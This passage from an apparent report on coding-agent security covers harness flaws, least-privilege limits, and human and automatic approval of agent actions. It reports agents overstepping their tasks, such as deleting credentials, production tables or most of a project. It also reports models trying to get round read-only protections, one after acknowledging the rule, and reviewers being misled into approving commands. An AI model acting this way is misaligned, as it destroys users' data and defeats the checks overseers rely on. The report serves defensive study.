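The existence of an approval prompt supports Wiz's position. If trusting a folder covered everything the agent might do there, Claude Code would not need approval for individual edits. The prompt exists because some edits deserve a separate decision, and the user can't make that decision without knowing which file will change. Folder trust therefore doesn't excuse a prompt that names the wrong file, though it is a reasonable answer to complaints about what a project's own code does after the user runs it.

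Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a major hacking contest, also allowed attacks through malicious projects. Rashidi reports that an attack could start from a web page, repository or other file the contestant controlled, as long as it worked through a common use of the agent. Attacks that depended on the user switching permissions off were excluded. Contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, though the vendors already knew about several of those in Claude Code and Codex.

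Vendors have responded inconsistently to these reports. Google fixed the flaw that Wiz found in Antigravity but declined Adversa's report on its command-line agents, describing the attack as something users do to themselves. OpenAI declined Adversa's report because the user approves the copy command. Cursor treated it as a duplicate of a flaw it already knew about.

Claude Code changed despite the rejection, but the accounts conflict about when. Anthropic told Wiz in July that a warning about links had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and Adversa found no warning for copy commands in 2.1.128. The February warning may have covered only some kinds of edit. Adversa found a better prompt in 2.1.129, though it could still hide a sensitive target in a secondary option. Wiz says that versions from 2.1.173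 identify the real file and warn the user before writing to a sensitive one.

Cursor's defence of the Git flaw was weaker than Anthropic's position. The company argued that customers choose which projects to open and share responsibility for their contents, but developers often open an unfamiliar project to decide whether it is safe. Cursor also pointed out that the flaw affected only Windows and required a planted program. But downloading the project was enough to plant the program, and Cursor ran it without asking the user.

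Cursor recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* objects that the setting is off by default and that restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. Cursor also had not shown that the setting blocked this attack, which ran while the project was loading. The doubt was justified, because Copilot's command-line tool had run a planted program before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

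Mindgard accepts that a company may decide which reports earn a reward, but treats protecting customers as a separate decision. Cursor's later fix supports this distinction, because the company changed how its editor finds Git without ever saying that the report belonged in its bounty programme.

### Keeping the tools current

For bundled components, the main remedy is to follow upstream releases more closely. However, faster updates can introduce bugs. In September, a change in Cursor 3.19 made the editor crash on Linux, especially during agent sessions. Staff told affected users to return to 3.18.25, which was still recent enough to include the Git fix. A vendor can reduce this risk by copying urgent security fixes into a stable version while it tests the larger update.

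Vendors should also publish the version of every major component and the security fixes they have copied into it. Customers on Cursor's forum asked for a software bill of materials, a list of all the components in a product, which a company could use to check for itself whether a new Chromium flaw affects its developers. Outsiders who don't have this information must rely on version numbers that may make a product look more vulnerable or safer than it is.

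Each advisory should name the version that contains the fix. A customer who asked Cursor for an official statement said their company's security team had suspended use of the editor after Mindgard's disclosure. The company's own tests suggested the flaw was gone, but it had no confirmation from Cursor. Cursor's staff later confirmed the fix in the same thread and promised to improve how they communicate such issues.

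File access needs a change in the harness. Wiz and Adversa recommend much the same procedure, and the flaws in Cursor and the check-then-use research suggest two additions, refusing when the check fails and writing only to the file that was checked:

1. The harness follows every link to find the real destination. If it can't, it refuses the action.
2. It shows the user that destination and gives a clear warning if the file is outside the workspace.
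3. It waits for an answer before changing anything.
4. It writes to the destination it showed, after confirming that nothing has changed in the meantime.

The same procedure has to cover commands that copy or move files, or an agent can bypass it, as in Adversa's test. An accurate prompt helps only if the user reads it, and people who see many prompts tend to approve them by habit. When a harness starts a helper program, it should use a full path to a trusted location and never search the project folder for it.

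Users can do less about bundled components than about the other flaws, because only the vendor can replace the Chromium inside an editor. They can still install updates promptly and check the version afterwards. Amazon's fix normally installs automatically, but if a company's network settings block it, someone has to update the plugin by hand.

The safest assumption is that an unfamiliar project may run code as soon as a tool opens it. Mindgard recommends opening such projects in an isolated virtual machine or another disposable environment. On company computers running Windows, administrators can also block programs from starting inside project folders. Mindgard advises blocking by folder rather than by the fingerprints of known malicious files, which attackers can easily change. Blocking a whole folder may also stop programs that developers build and test themselves, so the rule works best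 on a folder kept for unreviewed projects.

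## Why useful autonomy needs wide permissions

A coding agent could do serious damage even if its vendor had fixed every known flaw in the harness. The argument that useful autonomy makes this risk unavoidable has four steps:

1. A coding task requires powerful abilities. The agent has to run code that nobody has read, download packages and use credentials.
2. Each ability also serves an attacker or a mistaken agent. A connection that downloads a package can also send out a password, and a program that runs tests can also delete files.
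3. Nobody knows the exact permissions before the task begins, because they depend on what the agent finds along the way.
4. A boundary fixed in advance therefore blocks some of the work, leaves unneeded permissions open, or does both.

When Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, they wrote that the default should be no access. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that coding agents usually start from the opposite default because they inherit the user's access.

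The principle is also harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, compares agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. With an agent, the user types the job as a sentence, and the job can change as the work proceeds.

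### Excess permission in an ordinary task

Excess permission is what the agent has beyond what its task requires:

excess permission = permissions granted − permissions the task needs

A fixed permission boundary that never blocks an agent's tasks must allow everything that any of those tasks needs. During any one task, the agent therefore also has every permission that only its other tasks use, so an agent with more varied work needs a looser boundary.

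Suppose the spreadsheet package used by the online shop's sales report has a new release. The developer asks the agent to update the package and open a pull request. The table covers an agent that runs with the developer's permissions and no sandbox.

| Step | What the task needs | Usual grant | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find where the program uses the package | Read the project's code | Read every file the developer can read | Login keys, personal documents, other projects |
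| Download the new release | Contact one package registry | Contact any address | Every other place that could receive stolen data |
| Update the manifest, lock file and report code | Change a few project files | Change every file the developer can change | The rest of the project and the developer's own settings |
| Run the tests | Run the project and the package with test data | Run any program, with any stored credentials | Production databases and cloud accounts |
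| Open the pull request | Push one branch and open one request | Use the developer's credential for the code host | Other branches and repositories |

Nobody could have filled in the "needs" column with confidence beforehand. If the new release renames a function, the agent has to edit every file that calls it. If the release requires another package from the company's private registry, the agent needs access to a second network address and perhaps another credential.

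Removing all the excess permissions would still not make the task safe. Running the tests runs the new release, and a malicious release can damage the project using permissions the task needs.

### Why permission to run Python is so broad

Permission rules often name a program, such as Python, without describing what the agent can do with it. An agent that may edit project files and run Python can write and run a script that reads or deletes files, connects to other computers or starts more programs. Unless something else restricts the script, it can do anything the user's account can do.

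*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a request to run a Python setup script as an example of a misleading permission prompt. The command looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever the script contains. Rules that block particular commands have a similar weakness. Blocking the system's delete command does not stop a Python script from deleting the same file with its own function.

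Rules on the agent's built-in tools don't solve this problem. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and found that access checks are tied to individual tools. When the file-editing tool blocked a change, the agent could still make the same change through the shell, which runs ordinary commands.

An agent barred from running Python can't run a Python project's tests, because those tests are Python programs. The same problem applies to build tools and test runners in other languages. Limits enforced by the operating system work better because they also apply to whatever a program does once it is running.

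### What fixed limits cost

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work fixed permission limits prevent agents from doing. Twelve agents attempted 89 command-line tasks under three policies. The loosest gave them administrator rights and an open network. The next removed administrator rights. The strictest also limited network access to 205 approved domains and made most folders read-only.

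Every agent's task completion rate fell under the strictest policy, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. The average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade.

The network list shows that a fixed boundary can be too tight and too loose at the same time. It blocked 21 of the 30 domains that the benchmark's standard solutions used and allowed almost 200 that they never used. Agents could usually find a substitute, such as the same package from an approved source, and only one task became impossible because of the network limits alone. But in two tasks that the researchers examined closely, the median cost of a run roughly tripled, mostly because agents rebuilt tools or looked for other data.

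Some restrictions reduced success more than others. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when agents lost administrator rights, and only slightly further, to 65.1%, under the strictest policy. Limits on files and networks may therefore reduce success less than a developer would expect, at least for agents that have already lost administrator rights. The study measured how restrictions affected task success but did not test how many attacks they would stop. Davidovich and colleagues work at Accomplish AI, which funded the study.

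### Reports of file damage

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of boundary failures in 13 harnesses, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

Among the incidents and attacks, 44% involved changing files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42% of cases, the harm reached outside the project. Of the reports that indicated whether the user could recover, 40% described permanent loss of at least some data or an irreversible leak.

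The researchers then looked for causes in all 290 reports. One report could have several.

| Source of the failure | Reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | The shell bypassed a rule, or a fixed policy was too loose or too strict |
| Model | 168 | The agent pursued the wrong goal, exceeded the task or misused a command |
| User | 105 | The user turned approvals off or accepted an unclear request |

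Fixed policies contributed to 130 reports, and some of the failures began with a policy that was too strict. One Cursor user wanted the agent to remove duplicate files, but the delete protection setting offered no way to allow only those deletions. The user switched it off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Attackers played a small part. Prompt injection was a factor in 21 reports, while the model took a wrong action in 130. Written instructions often failed to prevent these actions. In 28 reports, the harness had removed the instruction from the model's prompt while shortening a long session.

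These counts don't measure how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions went well and people are more likely to report a disaster. An AI agent also labeled most of the reports first, and the researchers then reviewed its labels. The study's emphasis on the harness suits the researchers' own remedy, a new kind of file system, but the individual reports support that emphasis well enough.

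### Overeager actions on harmless tasks

An agent may also use excess permission when nobody has attacked it and the request is harmless. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 such tasks and ran them about 7,500 times with the harnesses' permission checks turned off. In one task, the user asked for a general tidy-up of a folder that held some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four products tested deleted the credentials.

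Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI took an overeager action in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. The rate for OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before continuing, was 0.2% to 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across harnesses, so the model is not the only factor.

In paired tests, Claude Code never went beyond its task when the prompt specified exactly what it could touch, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed those limits from the prompt. A developer can write such limits for a cleanup, but would struggle to write them for a long repair whose steps are still unknown.

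Other studies report both higher and lower rates. *SNARE* (2026) built its scenarios from 24 known types of overeager behaviour, and about one in five harmless tasks led to an unauthorised action. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents requests with important details missing, and the agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Both studies designed their tasks to expose such mistakes, so neither rate applies to ordinary work.

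In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) came closer to ordinary work by having three recent models continue 100 real coding sessions. Another model played the user and supplied the results of commands. Average overeagerness was 1.4 to 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten sessions received the lowest score. But when the user only asked questions, the models still changed files in 6% to 31% of sessions.

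If agents could reliably identify the permissions a task needs, they could set their own limits. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tested this by asking models to write the file permissions for 120 command-line tasks. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that leading models omitted necessary access and also granted unnecessary access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of tool choice across 544 scenarios, in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

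Training can improve this judgement. Tu and Tu score an action on six kinds of authority, including whether it changes data, reads secrets or reaches outside the test environment. For each kind, they calculate

excess used = the larger of zero and (authority used − authority needed)

Excess authority covers what the agent does or tries to do, whereas excess permission also includes access that it never uses. Tu and Tu trained a small model to complete tasks with as little excess authority as possible. The share of runs that completed the task but used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share that succeeded safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. These figures come from the best of three training runs, on tasks that the researchers generated themselves. They recommend such training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

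### How much privilege defences leave open

Most security tests record whether an attack succeeded. An agent can pass such a test by ignoring the attacker, even if its defences would have allowed the harmful action. *AJAR* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool, Ajar, that instead presents a defence with actions the task does not need and records which ones it would allow.

The researchers used 97 office and personal tasks, covering banking, Slack messages, travel and workspace software. In one, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which requires changing the amount of one regular payment. With the same tool, the agent could also redirect another payment to a stranger, so a rule that only names permitted tools cannot allow the first action and block the second.

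Ajar gives each unneeded action a weight of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on how far its effects reach and whether anyone can undo them. It then calculates

privilege left open = weight of unneeded actions allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded actions tested

If a test contained only an unneeded balance check with a weight of 1 and a payment to a stranger with a weight of 27, a defence that allowed only the balance check would score 1/28, or about 4%. A defence that allowed only the payment would score 27/28, or about 96%.

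The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the defences' decisions. The last two columns come from separate runs in which an agent attempted the tasks.

| Defence | Privilege left open | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
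| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Stricter limits did not always reduce task completion. Progent, which writes a list of permitted actions for each task, left slightly less access open than AC4A without reducing the number of tasks completed, while AC4A lowered the completion rate by 35 percentage points. Auto mode left the most access open, partly because it is designed to stop destructive, irreversible or out-of-bounds actions rather than to grant the minimum access for each task.

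A list of permitted tools, with no limits on how the agent used them, left 35.5% open. A list written from the known solution, with every detail specified, left only 0.2% open and still allowed 91% of the required actions. A boundary can therefore be both tight and useful when whoever writes it already knows the solution. Developers don't know the solution at the start of a task, which helps explain the conflict between autonomy and security.

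These results are only indirect evidence about coding agents, because none of the tasks involved programming. In 73% of the tests, the researchers used their own rules to decide whether an action was necessary, without confirmation from the benchmark. The uncertainty ranges for the four defences other than auto mode overlap, so their exact order is unreliable.

### Permissions for each task

One reply to the argument is that an agent's permissions do not have to stay fixed. Iha et al. propose deriving them from the developer's task, so that a request to fix a failing test would not also let the agent change the system that releases the software. A separate service would issue a short-lived credential for each operation. They note that nobody has tested how well such designs work in software repositories.

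*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a case that shows the problem this would address. Three developers had turned off approvals for their agents, on machines whose credentials could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables during legitimate work. The tables were temporary and the developers had authorised the work, so no harm resulted, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

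Salomon and colleagues distinguish an agent's mandate, what people have asked and authorised it to do, from its effective authority, everything it can cause. They argue that a company should record a lasting gap between the two as a vulnerability, even if every product works as designed. In this case, they would make production access read-only by default and grant more temporarily when a task requires it. All three authors work at Bluebear Security, so they have a commercial interest in companies treating these gaps as vulnerabilities. The case is anonymous and does not show how common the problem is.

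Permissions can also change during a task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system that gives an agent access to a file for one step and revokes that access when the step ends. In its example, an agent changes a timeout setting in one file and then has to make the same change in another. The system then grants access to the second file but refuses a request for an unrelated notes file. Each permission lasts for less time this way, but someone still has to declare beforehand which extra files the agent may request.

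Ajar provides some evidence that updating permissions during a task can remove excess privilege without blocking many more necessary actions. Progent updates its policy as results arrive. When the researchers froze its first policy, the excess privilege left open rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of necessary actions it allowed hardly changed.

But a program that derives permissions from a request can misread it. For example, "Update the spreadsheet package" leaves unclear whether the agent may also upgrade Python. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a manipulated prompt could lead to broader permissions than the user intended.

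For repeated tasks, a team can avoid part of this problem by testing which permissions the tasks need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that checks the permissions a project's instruction files request. The tool removes one permission, repeats the coding task and runs the functional tests. If the task succeeds both with and without the permission, the tool marks that permission as unnecessary. A team that updates packages every week could use this method to set fairly tight limits on the agent's permissions. The method would help less with an unfamiliar bug, and even a routine update may need a permission that earlier updates did not.

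### Making actions reversible

Another reply is to let the agent act freely but keep its changes provisional. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command, and YoloFS stores any changes separately from the real files.
2. YoloFS shows the agent which files the command changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent returns to an earlier state and tries another approach.
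4. The user reviews the remaining changes at the end and decides whether to apply them.

The researchers tested YoloFS with 11 ordinary-looking commands that secretly damaged a project, such as a code formatter that deleted documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten cases and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the job, but the real files were still intact and the user could reject them.

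On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it had to ask the user an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. So an agent can have wide permissions to change local files and cause little lasting harm. But the test projects with hidden damage had at most 41 lines of code, and a user reviewing hundreds of real changes could easily miss a bad one.

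Some actions still cannot be undone. A file system cannot retrieve a password that has left the computer or reverse a change to a remote database. YoloFS therefore asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files, so the user must again decide what access the task needs.

For local file changes and routine tasks with known requirements, autonomy and security therefore conflict less than the four-step argument implies. The conflict remains strong when the agent needs an unexpected permission for an irreversible action.

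### When a rule blocks the task

Some tasks will require actions outside an agent's permissions, however well a team sets them. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule.

Lim and Neo tested three models on a task that required editing a read-only file. Without further instructions, the models tried to get around the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions. They may have treated the file's settings as a mistake. When the project's instructions said not to edit read-only files or change their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro made no such attempts. Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 sessions, and in one of them it acknowledged the rule before looking for a way around it.

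Under Microsoft's rule, some useful work will not get done. For the seven tasks that became impossible under the strictest policy in Davidovich and colleagues' tests, failure would be the correct result. In other tasks, agents succeeded by taking a different route that the policy allowed, such as downloading the same package from an approved source. A model that stopped at every obstacle would fail these tasks too. To follow Microsoft's rule without becoming much less useful, a model has to distinguish an allowed alternative from an attempt to evade a restriction. The agents in those tests saw only ordinary error messages, but a harness could make the distinction easier by reporting that a policy blocked the action and listing the alternatives it permits.

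## Who approves the agent's actions: people and automatic reviewers

When a task needs a permission that nobody granted in advance, the harness has to get a decision before the agent can continue. It can show the user a permission prompt, apply a rule the user wrote earlier, or send the request to an automatic reviewer. Claude Code and Codex gained automatic reviewers in spring 2026, and Claude Code now uses its reviewer by default.

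### How people answer permission prompts

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. For example, the user can check that the spreadsheet package's name is right before the agent installs it for the online shop.

Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from the 93% the company reported in March. Most requests are harmless, so this figure by itself doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

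Other usage data shows more clearly that many people avoid the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

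Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many approval requests. Users get used to approving because most requests are harmless, and reading them carefully takes time and rarely reveals a problem. A dangerous request is then easy to miss because it looks much like the hundreds before it.

Many approval prompts also give the user little information for judging the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most products show only the raw command on a single line. In the file-damage study by Zhong and colleagues, unclear prompts were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports, and users' decisions to turn approvals off were a factor in 80.

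Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users must reject plans because they prefer a different approach, not because of security concerns. Still, a plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command often doesn't.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the true level of attention is probably lower.

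Respondents' attention also depended on the request. About three-quarters said they look more closely when an agent's request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it fails when a dangerous command looks routine.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a preference. A developer who approves 50 install commands before a deadline may only be tired or in a hurry. A harness that learned from those clicks to approve the next one automatically would give the agent a lasting permission that the developer may not have meant to grant.

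### Whether more prompts can make an agent less safe

If a reviewer's attention is limited, each harmless request leaves less of it for a dangerous one that may come later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. A language model scored the risk of each action, and the simulated harness sent those that scored above a chosen threshold to a simulated human reviewer.

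The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a set capacity. After that, reliability falls:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The catch rate falls to 60% by the 45th request and is only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan tried different thresholds to find the one that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

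| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent for review at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, asking for approval of every action was worse than asking only about selected actions. An attacker could exploit this by surrounding a malicious action with many harmless requests.

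The simulation assumes that people tire, so it cannot show whether they do or how quickly. It also used an unusual set of actions, about two-thirds of them dangerous, so the percentages don't describe ordinary work. It does usefully show that extra prompts can reduce safety overall if attention falls steeply enough.

There may be no single correct answer about whether an action is safe. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe, but the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might disagree more or less.

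### Permission rules that users write in advance

A user could also avoid repeated prompts by setting a rule once, such as that the agent may never delete anything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea with 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

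One group approved every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer that allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automatic reviewer first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
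| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group that reviewed every action. The rules caused little of this difference, since only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead were approved automatically by an "allow" rule. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions.

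It is unclear why people who had written rules were more willing to approve. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk and the prompt was a formality. Yan compared three complete designs, so the study cannot isolate the cause. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because later recruits all went into the group with rules.

The results for the automatic reviewer may matter more for coding agents. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, but instead of blocking them it asked participants, who approved 46.1% of them. Even a reviewer that detects every problem gives limited protection if people often approve what it flags. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not make participants stricter, although 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue.

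Developers might write firmer rules than Yan's participants, and the unrequested actions were mostly milder than deleting a production database. But many developers will also find it hard to commit to a rule before they know what a task will involve.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode combines fixed rules with a second model that Anthropic calls a classifier. In the design that the company described in March 2026, a proposed action passes through these steps:

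1. The harness applies the user's own permission rules and a built-in list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file search. It suspends broad rules like "allow any Python program", because they would let the riskiest commands skip the later steps.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
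4. If the first stage flags the action, the second stage examines the same material again, this time reasoning through the decision before giving the final answer.
5. An approved action runs. If the classifier blocks it, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

The classifier judges whether the user authorised the particular action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block this because the job could belong to someone else.

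To make that judgement, the March classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. This prevents the explanations from swaying the classifier towards a bad decision and keeps hostile text in a web page or file from reaching it. A separate check scans tool output for prompt injection and adds a warning before the agent reads it.

Withholding the agent's explanations and tool output protects the classifier but also removes some context. If the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool output, the classifier did worse on the company's test of overeager actions.

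### False alarms and missed actions in March

Anthropic tested the March version, whose classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, used to measure how often auto mode blocked harmless work. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to an outsider.

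| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempts to send out data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode practical for long jobs. In a session of 250 tool calls, the first stage alone would block about 21 harmless actions, while the two stages together would block about one. A wrong block usually requires only another attempt, but 21 of them would often bring back the interruptions that auto mode is supposed to remove.

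The second stage increases the share of dangerous actions that are missed, because it only reviews actions that the first stage has flagged. It can release a dangerous action but cannot catch one that the first stage missed. With just 52 cases, the difference between miss rates of 6.6% and 17% amounts to about five actions. The true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

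In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but allowed the action on weak evidence of consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

The company wrote in March that auto mode was clearly better for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. Data it published in August suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

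### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review relies more on the sandbox. The Codex agent works freely within the sandbox's limits on files and network access, and the reviewer examines only requests to go beyond them. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer answers these requests in place of the user, and turning the feature on does not widen the sandbox.

The reviewer is another Codex agent with a narrower job. Unlike Anthropic's March classifier, it receives relevant tool output and the main agent's visible messages, and it can occasionally look up missing facts. It could therefore check where a job number came from, but hostile text in the tool output can also reach it.

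*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720.

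The reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning level. It approved 99.1% of the real requests that employees had approved in March 2026. Some of the employees' approvals may have been mistakes, so the other 0.9% is not exactly a false-positive rate.

OpenAI measured missed dangers mainly on artificial cases:

| Test | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Prompt injections that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% |
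| Prompt injections of all types, including deletion and tampering | 9.8% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 3.9% |

OpenAI says the additional misses in the third row were mostly actions too minor to block, and its researchers often agreed with the reviewer. The last test is easier because the reviewer passes if it rejects any one action in a dangerous sequence. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real overeager actions.

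After a denial, Codex instructs the agent not to seek the same result by another route and to continue only with a materially safer alternative. This addresses a problem that one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described. After several refusals, Codex stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee believed it had found a way around them. The instruction makes such workarounds less likely but cannot prevent them.

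Actions inside the sandbox never reach Auto-review, just as edits inside the project skip Claude Code's classifier. An agent could delete the only copy of an uncommitted file in the workspace without asking for approval. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases where testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they say the system does not guarantee security.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

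Anthropic's main evidence for making auto mode the default is a direct comparison with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the trial. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study concerned permissions.

Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. Auto mode judged the same commands.

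| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 of them, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

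Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. Even early in a session, they blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands, and this fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some may not have understood the commands or may have trusted the agent, and shorter sessions would not solve either problem.

The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of fatigue. Testers who quickly approve everything reach their 50th prompt sooner, so careless testers could be overrepresented late in the session. Randomizing the position of the dangerous prompt would have reduced this problem, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor did so.

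The 13.6% may not apply to developers in general. The testers had no project or data of their own to lose, and they were trying to complete a paid task. A developer who sees a command aimed at a familiar production database has more reason to stop and knows more about what the command could do. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating their work, which may have made them more careful.

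The trial also tested only commands that Anthropic, which ran the comparison for its own product, describes as clearly dangerous. Auto mode has a built-in list of dangerous actions to look for, so if the commands resembled that list, the trial favoured auto mode. Real overeager actions are harder to judge because they are usually somehow related to what the user asked.

Each session in the trial had one planted command, so the trial measured missed dangers but not false alarms, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's March figure of 0.4% suggests that auto mode does not block everything, but the company does not name the Claude Code version or classifier model used in the trial, so the two results may come from different versions.

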